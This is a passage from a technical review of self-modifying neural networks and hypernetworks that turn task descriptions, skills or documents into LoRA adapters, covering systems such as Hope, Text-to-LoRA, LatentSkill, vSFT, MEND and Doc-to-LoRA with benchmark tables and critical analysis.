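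When Irie and colleagues reset the weight changes every 50 steps instead of at the end of each game, the score fell to 16.1, so keeping the changes for longer helped. In Bigfish, one of the six games, self-modification raised the test score from 4.7 to 9.0, although an agent without it that trained only on Bigfish reached 15.8. The learning rates could range from 0 to 1 but stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 during the games. The keys and queries could still have varied a lot, so this doesn't settle how much the update rule changed. The self-modifying network was also slower, running 1,700 game steps per second compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for a network without fast weights.

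### Removing the outer optimiser

Gradient descent on $W_0$ is a human-designed learning algorithm that operates outside the matrix. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) asked whether self-modification could work without it.

According to one argument, a self-referential network can't represent anything that an ordinary network with memory can't, provided gradient descent chooses the starting values in both cases. A large enough ordinary network can store the self-referential network's current weights in its memory, compute what that network would compute, and write the changed weights back. It gives the same outputs for every sequence, though its own weights never change. The self-referential network may still be easier to train.

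A network with memory has fixed weights that must be set from outside, whereas a self-referential network can, in principle, reach good values for all its weights from a random start without an outer optimiser. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's method starts with one random network, which modifies itself while running on a task for 1,000 steps. The program stores the modified copy and then selects a stored network to run next, favouring those with higher average reward, but leaves all weight changes to the networks themselves.

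The tasks were tiny. In the first, the network chose between two options, one with a constant reward of 1 and the other with a constant reward of 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, it always chose the rewarded option, but hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well. On Cartpole, where the network has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and ended up balancing the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection favoured networks that were better at modifying themselves as well as at balancing. That is plausible, though the random noise had the same size throughout, and hill climbing might have closed some of the gap if it had adjusted its noise along the way. In the last test, the rewarded option switched at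 random times, and the networks learned to follow it if they received their reward as an input.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber call the evaluation "minimalistic" and leave open whether their selection procedure is a simple outer optimiser. The procedure does much of what an optimiser does, since it uses a score to decide which changes to keep.

### Learning not to forget

Ordinary training on one task after another tends to destroy earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) tried to have a self-referential matrix learn to avoid it, instead of designing a method by hand.

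The matrix reads labelled examples of task A, which turn $W_0$ into $W_A$, and then examples of task B, which turn $W_A$ into $W_{A,B}$. Gradient descent adjusts $W_0$ to reduce the sum of three errors:

$$-\log p(\text{A} \mid W_A) \;-\; \log p(\text{B} \mid W_{A,B}) \;-\; \log p(\text{A} \mid W_{A,B})$$

Each term measures how well the matrix labels a new image from the named task at that point. The third term penalises forgetting because it measures performance on task A again after the matrix has learned task B.

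The third term in the objective let the matrix retain task A after it processed task B. Accuracy on task A otherwise fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. Training curves showed that as the matrix got better at learning new tasks, it forgot old ones more, unless the objective penalised forgetting.

The main comparison used Split-MNIST, which presents the ten handwritten digits as five successive pairs. In the easier version, the model only has to tell apart the two digits in a pair, while in the harder version it has to choose among all ten. No method was allowed to store old images.

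| Method | Within pairs | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting (hand-designed) | 71.0% | not listed here |
| GeMCL (another meta-trained method) | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| Self-referential matrix, trained on two-task sequences | 72.2% | not applicable |
| The same, trained further on five-task sequences | 84.5% | 84.3% |

These are good results for a learned rule, since the matrix was trained on other images and received the digits only at test time. Training on all the digits together gives nearly 100% accuracy, though.

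The method did much worse against systems built on large pretrained vision models. Irie and colleagues added self-referential layers to such a model and tested it on simplified versions of two harder benchmarks, where it reached 68.3% and 61.5%. Prompt-based methods, which leave the pretrained model unchanged and train small additional inputs, score between 81% and 88% on the full versions. The matrix did poorly on some of the simplified tasks even in isolation, including one with only two classes, where it was right 67.6% of the time. Irie and colleagues conclude that the method needs meta-training on more varied data.

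### Nested Learning and Hope

Google researchers revived the idea for language models in November 2025 with *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which treats a model and its training procedure as nested learning processes, each with its own inputs and rate of change. A standard transformer has only two rates. Attention takes in every new token, while the other weights stay fixed after training. The paper compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories.

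Their architecture, Hope, combines two parts. The first is a self-modifying layer based partly on the self-referential matrices. The motivation is that a transformer computes keys and values with fixed matrices, so in the first layer the word "bank" gets the same key at the same position whether the text is about rivers or money. Hope instead has separate memories that generate the keys, the values, the learning rate and a decay factor, plus a main memory for content. All of them change as the model reads, and each can be a small network with several layers instead of a single matrix. Gradient descent trains their starting states.

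Each memory also generates its own target. The layer computes a value $v_t$ and feeds it to every memory, and each one stores its response to $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. So $v_t$ does here what the query did in the 2022 matrix. For memories that are plain matrices, the update simplifies to

$$M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1} + \eta_t\, M_{t-1}(v_t - 2k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the decay factor and $\eta_t$ the learning rate.

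The second part is the continuum memory system, a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, some after a few tokens and others after many. A standard transformer has one such block per layer and never updates it. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it. The blocks change by accumulated gradient steps, typically on next-token prediction error, so this half of Hope is a form of test-time training, not direct weight writing. Whether the changes last depends on the variant, and in one variant a block returns to its starting state whenever its stretch of text ends.

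Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, answering questions about new documents and finding facts in long texts. They call the results "promising" and the designs proofs of concept. Because Hope combines two new parts, a reader couldn't tell from a good overall score how much the self-modifying part contributed.

In *VisionHOPE*, a separate group, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), put that part on its own into an image-recognition network and found that the unconstrained update was unstable. The equation for $M_t$ shows how this can happen. With a key of length one, a value that is its exact opposite, a decay factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, one write multiplies whatever the memory holds under that key by $0.9 - 3 = -2.1$. If the same key and value came up ten times in a row, the stored numbers would grow about 1,700-fold. Because the memories also generate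 the next keys, values and learning rates, an error in one memory feeds into the others.

Peng and colleagues fixed this with two limits on the size of each write, and proved that under them a write can't amplify what the memories hold. They report competitive results on three standard image benchmarks, which suggests the mechanism works outside Google, but it needed a hand-designed restriction on how strongly the network can rewrite itself.

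Hope involves two other compromises. The matrix that computes queries stays fixed while the model reads. To process tokens in parallel, the software computes the keys, values and learning rates for a whole chunk of tokens using the memories as they were at the start of the chunk. The update rule therefore changes once per chunk rather than at every token.

### Is this open-ended self-improvement?

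The developers of these systems present them as steps towards machines that improve without limit. According to the 2022 paper, such networks can in principle learn to learn, learn to learn to learn, and so on, "in the sense of recursive self-improvement". The 2023 paper describes its method as an important step towards "open-ended continual metalearners".

The equations partly support the idea that a weight matrix can rewrite itself. One write can change the strength and direction of later writes, and the layer has no slow weights outside this process. But the form of the update, the number of weights and the surrounding layers are all fixed. In the game experiments, the matrix also reset to $W_0$ at the start of every episode, so any improvement in how it learned did not carry over to the next game.

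The standard for improvement comes from outside too. A change to the update rule can make later learning better or worse, and the equations don't measure which. Training by gradient descent measured that beforehand, on tasks that people had chosen. Schmidhuber wrote in 1993 that "usefulness" is defined solely by conventional performance evaluations. In the forgetting experiments, the learned rule followed its objective closely. The architecture could express a rule that preserves old tasks, but training produced one that erased them until Irie and colleagues added a term for remembering. In 2022, Irie and colleagues also acknowledged the opposite risk, that nothing guarantees the self-modifications will preserve the training objective over a long run.

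A system that improves its own ability to learn should need fewer examples for each successive task, and the gains should continue beyond the kinds of task it trained on. The 2022 paper leaves tests of self-improvement to future work. The 2023 paper calls this effect "learning acceleration" but focuses on accuracy and forgetting. Its results suggest the opposite of acceleration, since in longer sequences with more varied images, accuracy on old tasks gradually declined and accuracy on new ones was only moderate. The best evidence for acceleration is the faster progress on Cartpole, a single small task.

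Proponents reasonably reply that the 1993 papers claimed only that such networks are possible, with no limits in theory except time and storage. They argue that adaptation has been narrow so far because the meta-training was narrow, using only two or three image collections. The matrix that Irie and colleagues trained on three collections did better overall than one of the same size trained on two. They add that the text used to train large language models is so varied that it may already reward learning without forgetting, even without a special objective. Since a self-referential matrix, like other fast weights, doesn't grow with its input, it could in principle keep learning for a lifetime.

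More varied meta-training would probably widen the range of tasks that the starting matrix can adapt to, but none of these experiments has demonstrated a matrix that keeps widening its own range after training stops. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's method comes closest, because the changes it selects build on one another without a reset to a trained starting point. However, a reward that people defined still determines which copies run again, and the hardest task its networks learned was balancing a pole.

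## How does a task description become an adapter?

Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, uses a hypernetwork to generate weights for a separate, frozen base model, whereas a self-referential matrix generates changes to its own weights. A user describes a task in a sentence or two, such as naming the capital of a given country, and the hypernetwork outputs a LoRA adapter for that task in one forward pass.

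### From a sentence to 64 pairs of matrices

An existing text encoder, gte-large-en-v1.5, first turns the description into an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A trained layer then compresses the embedding to 64 numbers.

An adapter for Mistral-7B consists of 64 pairs of $A$ and $B$, one for each query and value projection. To produce each pair, the hypernetwork takes the 64 numbers that represent the description and appends 32 that identify the layer and 32 that identify the type of matrix. It learned both sets of appended numbers during meta-training. For a given description, the inputs for the query projection in layer 5 and the value projection in layer 20 differ only in the last 64 numbers.

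Four small blocks of ordinary network layers turn these 128 numbers into 512, and an output layer turns the 512 into the entries of $A$ and $B$. The software stacks all 64 inputs into one batch, so a single pass produces the whole adapter. Because the inputs don't affect one another, the matrices for layer 20 depend on the description but not on those for layer 5.

In the largest version, the output layer's weights start at zero, so every description initially gives the same adapter. The constants that the layer adds initially make $B$ zero, so this adapter has no effect on the base model. Charakorn and colleagues found that training was unstable and often failed without this kind of start.

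### The L, M and S versions

Text-to-LoRA comes in three sizes, which differ almost entirely in how much the output layer emits at once.

| Version | One output | Inputs per batch | Weights in the output layers | All trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | $A$ and $B$ together | 64 | 54.5 million | 55.3 million |
| M | $A$ or $B$ | 128 | 33.6 million | 34.3 million |
| S | One row of $A$ or one column of $B$ | 1,024 | 4.2 million | 4.9 million |

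The totals fit a design with one output layer for query projections and one for value projections. In L, at 512 connections per emitted number, the query layer takes 33.6 million weights and the value layer 21.0 million. M uses the same output layer for $A$ and $B$, and an extra learned vector selects which of the two it produces. S does the same but emits at most 4,096 numbers at a time, with another learned vector for the position within the matrix. Everything before the output layers takes about 0.7 million weights in each version.

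S is small because it reuses the same connections for all eight rows or columns, which limits how freely those rows or columns can differ. It did somewhat worse than the other versions in most tests, and it was the only one that didn't improve when the number of training tasks rose from 256 to 479.

### Copying adapters or training end to end

The training tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a crowd-sourced collection of language tasks. Charakorn and colleagues took 500 of them, set 11 aside for validation and removed 10 that overlapped with their tests, which left 479. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of each task from sampled questions and answers, and training used 128 descriptions per task. When the hypernetwork trained on the collection's own task definitions instead, its average score was 66.5, compared with 67.7 for the GPT-4o mini descriptions.

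The simpler way to train the hypernetwork is to have it copy existing adapters. A developer first trains a normal LoRA adapter for each task $i$, with matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$. Gradient descent then adjusts the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ until its output for the description $z_i$ matches them, entry by entry:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \big|\,(A_i, B_i) - H_\phi(z_i)\,\big|$$

This training needs little memory because the base model doesn't have to run. But someone has to make the library of adapters first.

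End-to-end training needs no library. The program adds the generated adapter to the base model, runs the model on examples from the task, and measures the error $\mathcal{L}$ in its answers:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(D_i;\; \theta + H_\phi(z_i)\big)$$

Here $D_i$ is the task's set of examples. As with Doc-to-LoRA, the error signal passes back through the generated weights into the hypernetwork. Any adapter that gives good answers is acceptable, whatever its weights.

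Copying worked well on tasks the hypernetwork was trained on. When Charakorn and colleagues trained it to copy nine adapters, one per benchmark, the copies averaged between 73.0 and 73.5, against 73.3 for the originals and 55.8 for the base model. Some copies scored higher than their originals. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the original adapter had overfitted and scored 69.9, below the base model's 72.8, while the copy from the S variant scored 84.2. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that imprecise copying reduced the overfitting.

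The copies got worse as the library grew. The 479 adapters contain 1.6 billion numbers, about 30 times the number of weights in L and 330 times the number in S. On ten of the training tasks, performance fell to about 65% of what the original adapters achieved and then levelled off.

On new tasks, hypernetworks trained by copying did only slightly better than putting the task description in the prompt. After about ten hours of training with each method, the copying versions averaged 61.8 over ten unseen benchmarks and the end-to-end versions averaged 66.3. Putting the description in the prompt gives 60.6.

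### Why copying fails on new tasks

A hypernetwork can handle a new description by interpolating if similar descriptions call for similar adapters. Charakorn and colleagues compared adapters for three of the benchmarks with all 479 training adapters and found no such pattern. The correlations between description similarity and weight similarity were −0.00, 0.01 and −0.01. The adapters' effects were related, however, as adapters with descriptions closer to a benchmark's tended to score better on it, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.27.

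One reason is that different matrices can have the same product. For example, if $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, $B = 2$ and $A = 3$ give a change of 6, and so do $B = -2$ and $A = -3$. If the library contains both versions for two similar tasks, a network that has to match both will tend towards values in between. Halfway between them, $B$ and $A$ are both 0, so the change is 0 too. At rank 8, the eight pairs of columns and rows can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and each pair can also have its signs flipped, so every change has more than 10 million equivalent versions, not counting rescaled ones.

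This is only part of the explanation. When Charakorn and colleagues compared the products $BA$ instead of the separate matrices, similar tasks had somewhat similar changes, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.38. But a hypernetwork trained to copy the products did no better on new tasks. Two training runs on related tasks can evidently reach different weight changes, not just different ways of writing the same change. It may also be that the copying version produces something close to the average training adapter when given an unfamiliar description, since it scored 61.8 and a plain average of the training adapters' entries scored 60.9.

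Research on other weight generators suggests a similar weakness. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four methods that learn from collections of trained networks to generate new ones, either small image classifiers or networks that each encode a three-dimensional shape. For every method, almost all the generated networks closely resembled networks from the training collection or lay between them. With HyperDiffusion, which generates shapes, 94.4% of the new networks were within a distance of 10 of some training network, although any two training networks were at least 50 apart.

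The generated networks performed well, so scores alone had not revealed the problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared them with copies of the training networks that had random noise added. For three of the four methods, the noisy copies were about as accurate as the generated networks and differed about as much from the originals. The fourth method, p-diff, did better than noise, but averaging 16 training networks worked about as well. Using larger or smaller generators, shortening training and adding regularisation didn't solve the problem.

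None of the four methods produces adapters for language models, so the result applies to the copying version of Text-to-LoRA only by analogy, and even less to the end-to-end version. Zeng and colleagues distinguish hypernetworks from the methods they tested because hypernetworks learn from task performance rather than from finished weights.

### The zero-shot test

The main experiment tested the end-to-end version on ten benchmarks it had not trained on (zero-shot). Six are multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reading, two test Python programming, and the other two cover yes-or-no questions and mathematical word problems. For each benchmark, the hypernetwork generated adapters from three descriptions, and the reported score is their average. HumanEval, one of the programming tests, has no training questions, so it cannot have a task-specific adapter. The comparison with task-specific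 adapters therefore uses the eight benchmarks that have a common average.

| Method | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0 | 66.5 |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA S | 65.9 | 71.6 |
| Text-to-LoRA M | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| Text-to-LoRA L | 67.7 | 73.9 |
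| A separate adapter trained on each benchmark | – | 75.8 |

Text-to-LoRA L gains 11.9 points over the base model, but a single fixed adapter that ignores the task description gains 10.5. So about 88% of the improvement doesn't depend on generating a different adapter for each task.

Much of this shared gain could come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. On Winogrande, where every question has two options, the base model scored 45.0, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that it lost points for the form of its answers as well as their content. Most of the benchmarks and many of the training tasks are multiple-choice, so an adapter trained on all the tasks can fix this problem across those benchmarks.

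The remaining 1.4-point advantage is fragile. More than half of it comes from a single benchmark, OpenBookQA, where Text-to-LoRA scored 75.5 and the shared adapter 68.0. On mathematical word problems, the shared adapter was ahead by 1.7 points. The table also shows the best model of each size from several runs with different numbers of training tasks. In another set of runs, which kept the amount of training roughly fixed, L reached only 66.6 with all 479 tasks. The lead over a shared adapter was 0.4 points when the base model was Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 points when it was Gemma-2-2B. For Llama, putting the description into the prompt gave 75.9, and Text-to-LoRA gave 76.9.

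Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), an outside group, repeated the comparison in *Zhyper* with copies they trained themselves. Text-to-LoRA at rank 16 scored 66.4 and a shared adapter scored 65.4. The group found no statistically significant difference among these two and their own system. A test on only ten benchmarks could easily miss a one-point difference, but the result is more credible because it does not favour the group's own system over the shared adapter.

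The small average gap between Text-to-LoRA and task-specific adapters is also less impressive than it looks. Text-to-LoRA scores far lower on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending to a passage (66.5 against 92.6). It makes up for this on PIQA and Winogrande, where the task-specific adapters did unusually badly. When Abdalla and colleagues trained their own task-specific adapters, the one for PIQA scored 86.1 instead of 69.9. Their results on the same eight benchmarks average 75.9 for task-specific adapters and 71.9 for Text-to-LoRA, a gap of 4.0 points rather than 1.9.

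### Does the description make a difference?

If a shared adapter does nearly as well, the hypernetwork might be producing almost the same adapter every time. To test how much the description matters, Charakorn and colleagues gave wrong descriptions to the version that had copied nine benchmark adapters, and averaged the scores over the three sizes.

Adapters generated from training descriptions scored 73.3, and those from new descriptions of the right task scored 72.2. Descriptions of a different task lowered the score to 51.4, below the base model's 55.8 without an adapter. Random strings, such as a line of repeated letters, gave 63.5. Misleading descriptions were therefore worse than meaningless ones for L and M, though random strings were slightly worse for S.

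The copying version clearly responds to its input, and a wrong adapter can do harm. But this version had memorized nine distinct adapters, so picking the wrong one was bound to hurt performance. The end-to-end version, the one that works on new tasks, may be less sensitive to its input. A plot of the network's internal activity for unseen descriptions shows separate clusters for different benchmarks, with the two programming tests close together. So the adapters do differ by task, although the plot can't show how much these differences affect the answers.

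Charakorn and colleagues also give an example of steering by description. The base model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 240 instead of 260. An adapter generated from "solve this task please" didn't help. Adapters generated from two fuller descriptions, one about mathematical reasoning and one about thinking like a programmer, both led to 260, and the second also produced a numbered list of steps. A single example chosen for illustration is weak evidence, but it shows the kind of control that a shared adapter can't offer.

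GPT-4o mini wrote the benchmark descriptions too, after seeing sampled questions and answers. Real users may write less helpful ones. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions could make the adapters worse, and suggest having a language model rewrite the descriptions first.

### Changing the input or the output

Later systems keep the basic idea and change what goes into the hypernetwork or what comes out.

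In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replace the task description with a handful of prompts from the task, without answers. A text encoder turns the prompts into embeddings, and a convolutional decoder expands them into a full set of LoRA matrices. A user who has example questions but no answers would not need to describe the task.

This system learns from pairs of prompts and trained adapters, so it uses the copying method that failed for Text-to-LoRA. Liang and colleagues nevertheless report average gains of up to 30% over "the strongest training LoRAs" on unseen tasks. Those appear to be adapters trained for other tasks, which are much easier to beat than an adapter trained for the task at hand. The claim also doesn't show how the system compares with one shared adapter. Still, the result is some evidence that copying can generalise with a different input and decoder.

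Zhyper reduces the output. For each target matrix it trains one pair $A$ and $B$, which all tasks share, and the hypernetwork generates only a short vector $z$ that scales the connection between them:

$$\Delta W = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,A$$

At rank 8, $z$ has eight numbers, each of which scales one of the adapter's eight directions. For the 64 matrices in Mistral-7B, the hypernetwork outputs 512 numbers in total instead of 3.4 million. Zhyper has 4.2 million trainable weights, 3.4 million of them in the shared matrices. It scored 65.9, half a point below a version of Text-to-LoRA with 110 million weights.

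The drawback is that every adapter has to use the same directions, so a task that needs a direction outside this set can't get it. This restriction reduced performance very little on these benchmarks, which fits the earlier finding that most of the improvement is common to all the tasks. Abdalla and colleagues also used Zhyper to adapt a model to descriptions of cultures, where people might want different answers to the same question. A single shared adapter can't provide different answers, so this use suits a hypernetwork better than benchmarks with one right answer do.

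*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Profile-to-PEFT, a hypernetwork that turns an encoded user profile into an adapter. The usual alternative is to train one adapter per user, which takes a lot of computation and is slow to update when a user's history changes. Tan and colleagues report that their system outperformed both this method and personalisation through the prompt, and that it also worked for users unlike those in its training data. The result is plausible because an adapter trained on one person's history can easily overfit, while a hypernetwork draws on what it learned from many people.

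### Skills for agents

An agent often has to follow a long written procedure, called a skill, for a type of task. Normally the software repeats the skill in the prompt at each step. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that converts the skill into a rank-8 adapter once, so the agent can then work without the text.

The base model is Qwen3-8B, and the hypernetwork has the same architecture as SHINE, one of the systems for documents. The hypernetwork writes changes to seven matrices in every layer, compared with two in Text-to-LoRA. In the first of two training stages, it reads about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub. Half the time it gets the whole document, and the base model has to reproduce it using only the adapter. Otherwise it gets just the beginning, and the base model has to write out the full document. The second stage uses 737 records of tasks that OpenAI's o3 model carried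 out. Each adapter is used for a whole task, so it can't be tailored to a single step.

The tests were ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and Search-QA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching. ALFWorld has a "seen" part that resembles its training tasks and a less familiar "unseen" part.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
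| Qwen3-8B alone | 43.6% | 47.0% | 28.1% |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% | 32.6% |
| One trained adapter per skill | 45.7% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7% | 47.8% | 27.7% |
| SHINE | 59.3% | 61.2% | 34.1% |
| LatentSkill | 74.3% | 69.4% | 35.6% |

The three hypernetworks were trained on the same 737 records. Since SHINE and LatentSkill also share an architecture, the difference between them probably comes mainly from the first training stage, on skill documents. Text-to-LoRA did worse than leaving the skill in the prompt, perhaps because it compresses a long procedure into one embedding. LatentSkill also shortened ALFWorld prompts by about 64%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that was absent from training, it scored 23.9, compared with 10.3 for the base model and 6.7 with the skill in the prompt.

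Success depends heavily on the adapter's strength. Multiplying the generated weight change by 0.6 gave the best result on the seen tasks. At a factor of 1.2, success fell to 22.9% on the seen tasks and 8.2% on the unseen ones, far below the base model. The 74.3% in the table is slightly optimistic because it equals the best result among the nine strengths tested on the same tasks. The 69.4% for unseen tasks is a fairer figure, since a different factor would have given 70.9%.

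The experiments also supplied the right skill for every task, whereas a working agent would have to choose one or combine several. On 31 tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, the agent succeeded 21 times with only the matching skill's adapter. Adding the adapter of a complementary skill reduced this to 20, apparently because both skills contained the same general advice and combining the adapters applied it twice. The agent succeeded 25 times when the developers split the skills into parts, converted each part separately and included the common parts only once.

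### Rewriting an adapter after each failure

All these systems write an adapter once and then leave it in place. *vSFT* (November 2026) describes an agent that gets a new adapter after each failed attempt at a task.

The agent, Qwen3-4B, first tries the task with an adapter generated from its general instructions and a few examples. If it fails, a supervisor model reads the record of the attempt, along with a similar task that was solved, and writes feedback. This consists of a diagnosis of what went wrong and a skill that may be useful more generally. The hypernetwork then generates a new adapter, and the agent tries again, up to ten times in all. For attempt $t$, the agent's weights are

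$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta + H_\phi\big(p, F, M^{(t)}\big)$$

where $p$ is the general instructions, $F$ the examples and $M^{(t)}$ the most recent feedback. Each new adapter replaces the previous one, so the changes don't accumulate in the weights. The agent's experience accumulates as text, and the hypernetwork converts that text from scratch each time.

The hypernetwork has 421 million weights and starts from the trained version of Doc-to-LoRA. Without further training, its success rates were near zero. The developers collected successful attempts by agents that had the instructions and feedback in their prompts. They then gave this text to the hypernetwork instead of the agent, and trained the hypernetwork until the agent with the generated adapter took the same actions.

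Reflexion, an earlier method, is the closest comparison because it also allows ten attempts, though it puts the feedback into the prompt. GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement-learning methods that train the agent in advance. The ALFWorld scores are averages of the seen and unseen parts.

| Method | Attempts | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 57.2% | 18.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 84.0% | 44.2% |
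| GiGPO | 1 | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| vSFT | 1 | 64.7% | 24.5% |
| Reflexion | Up to 10 | 78.8% | 30.8% |
| vSFT | Up to 10 | 92.7% | 49.0% |

In these runs the supervisor was another copy of the same small model, so the advantage over Reflexion doesn't come from a more capable teacher. Feedback written into the weights seems to have changed the agent's behaviour more reliably than feedback in the prompt. The advantage persisted when the developers looked only at tasks that both methods initially failed.

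On a first attempt, vSFT was far behind GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and overtook it only by retrying. Extra attempts alone can't explain vSFT's lead, because GRPO with nine attempts per task reached only 85.8% on ALFWorld. But the retries depend on a simulator that reports whether each attempt succeeded, and an agent doing real work would often have no such signal.

Stronger supervisors helped, though not consistently. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 49.0% to 54.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the supervisor and to 56.0% with GLM-5.1, but the newer GLM-5.2 reached only 52.4%. When the larger Qwen-Plus both supervised the small agent and generated its training data, the agent reached 62.0%, slightly more than the 59.8% that the much larger Qwen3.8-Max achieved with Reflexion.

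Each adapter serves one task and replaces the previous adapter, so the learning doesn't last. The developers therefore merged the adapters from successfully completed tasks and tested the merged adapter on different tasks from the same simulation. It clearly improved on vSFT's usual first attempt. Summarising the same feedback into a permanent list of skills in the prompt helped much less.

The adapters also had side effects. With an adapter generated for household chores, the agent's average score on unrelated long-text tasks fell from 44.3 to 38.6. Its accuracy at looking up stored values fell from 54.6 to 12.4, but its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 17.8 to 64.3.

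## How does a document become an adapter?

Making an adapter for a document is harder than making one for a task because the adapter must supply information the base model doesn't have. Liu and colleagues point out that a task description changes a model's style or brings out abilities it already has, while a document can contain facts that are new to the model or contradict what it learned in training. A single adapter shared by all tasks achieved about 88% of Text-to-LoRA's gain, but a shared adapter is useless for recalling facts from a particular document. If a manual gives a four-digit reset code, an adapter that doesn't depend on the manual has one chance in 10,000 of producing it.

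Small differences between texts also matter more. Two manuals that differ only in the code would have nearly the same embedding, so a hypernetwork that starts from a single embedding, as Text-to-LoRA does, would write nearly the same adapter for both. Charakorn and colleagues found that Text-to-LoRA couldn't effectively store the content of whole documents. They attribute this to its narrow training data, but the single embedding probably contributed.

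### Editing one fact at a time

Earlier systems edited single facts. MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) described in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from one example, such as a question about who leads a country and the name of the new leader. It runs the model on this example and computes the gradient, as fine-tuning would. Applying the gradient directly tends to make a poor edit, because the model may learn the answer only for that exact wording, or its answers to unrelated questions may change too. MEND therefore passes the gradient through a small trained network and applies the output to the model's weights instead.

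The full gradient of a large matrix would be too big an input for a small network, but it has a simple structure. For each token $t$, it is the outer product of two vectors, the input $u_t$ to the matrix and the error signal $\delta_t$ at its output. The editor network turns these into two new vectors, $\tilde u_t$ and $\tilde\delta_t$, and the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^\top$$

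where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. Working with two vectors instead of a full matrix is the same saving that fast weight programmers make with their keys and values.

Meta-training adjusts the editor's weights $\phi$ over many sample edits to minimise

$$-c\,\log p_{W'}(y' \mid x') \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{W'}(\cdot \mid x_0)\big)$$

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer $y'$ to a rephrased question $x'$. The second is small when the model's answer to an unrelated question $x_0$ stays the same. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

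MEND falls between fine-tuning and generating weight changes directly. Like fine-tuning, it needs a training example and a gradient at update time, but a meta-trained network outputs the weight change.

The editor is unreliable over many edits. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, edits succeeded less often as the number applied together grew. Applying them one after another is also a problem, because the editor learned from gradients of the original model and each edit moves the model further from it. Side effects that hardly matter for one edit can also add up over hundreds. A product manual may well contain hundreds of facts, and someone would have to write each one out as an example.

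*PropMEND* (2025) addressed a different weakness: edited models can often repeat a new fact but not use it. Its editor takes the gradient from a plain statement of the fact and is meta-trained so that the edited model correctly answers questions combining the fact with other knowledge. This nearly doubled accuracy on the harder questions of an existing benchmark. The advantage was much smaller for people, places and relations absent from meta-training. The method also still needs a gradient for every update.

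### From activations to weights

Once its hypernetwork is trained, Doc-to-LoRA (February 2026) can turn a document into an adapter without using training examples or computing gradients. Its main base model was Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers.

The frozen base model first processes the document. For each token, every layer produces a vector of 2,304 numbers, called an activation, so a 300-token passage gives 300 vectors per layer. These vectors already contain the results of that processing, so the hypernetwork doesn't have to learn to interpret text from scratch.

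The hypernetwork then has to turn a variable number of vectors into an adapter of fixed shape. For each layer it uses eight learned queries, one for each rank of the adapter. Each query scores all the token vectors and takes a weighted average of their contents, as attention does inside a language model. After several rounds, the hypernetwork has eight vectors of 512 numbers, however long the text was.

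An output layer expands each of the eight vectors into 11,520 numbers, of which 9,216 form a row of $A$ and 2,304 form a column of $B$. In each layer of the base model, the resulting rank-8 adapter changes one matrix, the "down projection" at the end of the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The complete adapter has 2.4 million numbers. Each base-model layer has its own output layer with 5.9 million weights. Together, these output layers hold about half of the hypernetwork's 309 million weights, and all the base-model layers share the rest.

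For a long document, the software splits the text into $K$ chunks, generates an adapter for each one and stacks them:

$$\big[\,B^{(1)} \cdots B^{(K)}\,\big]\begin{bmatrix}A^{(1)}\\ \vdots\\ A^{(K)}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B^{(k)}A^{(k)}$$

For a document split into $K$ chunks, the stacked adapter has rank $8K$, and its effect is the sum of the separate weight changes. In the main version, a chunk has up to 8,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token report gets four adapters and a rank of 32. But a 300-token note gets the same rank as an 8,000-token chapter, 8, because each fits in one chunk.

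The base model and the hypernetwork process each chunk separately, so a chunk's adapter can't include information found only in other chunks. If the first chapter names the director of a company and the ninth refers only to "the director", the adapter for the ninth chapter can't include the name. The base model has to connect the name to the ninth chapter when it answers a question.

### Learning from the model's own answers

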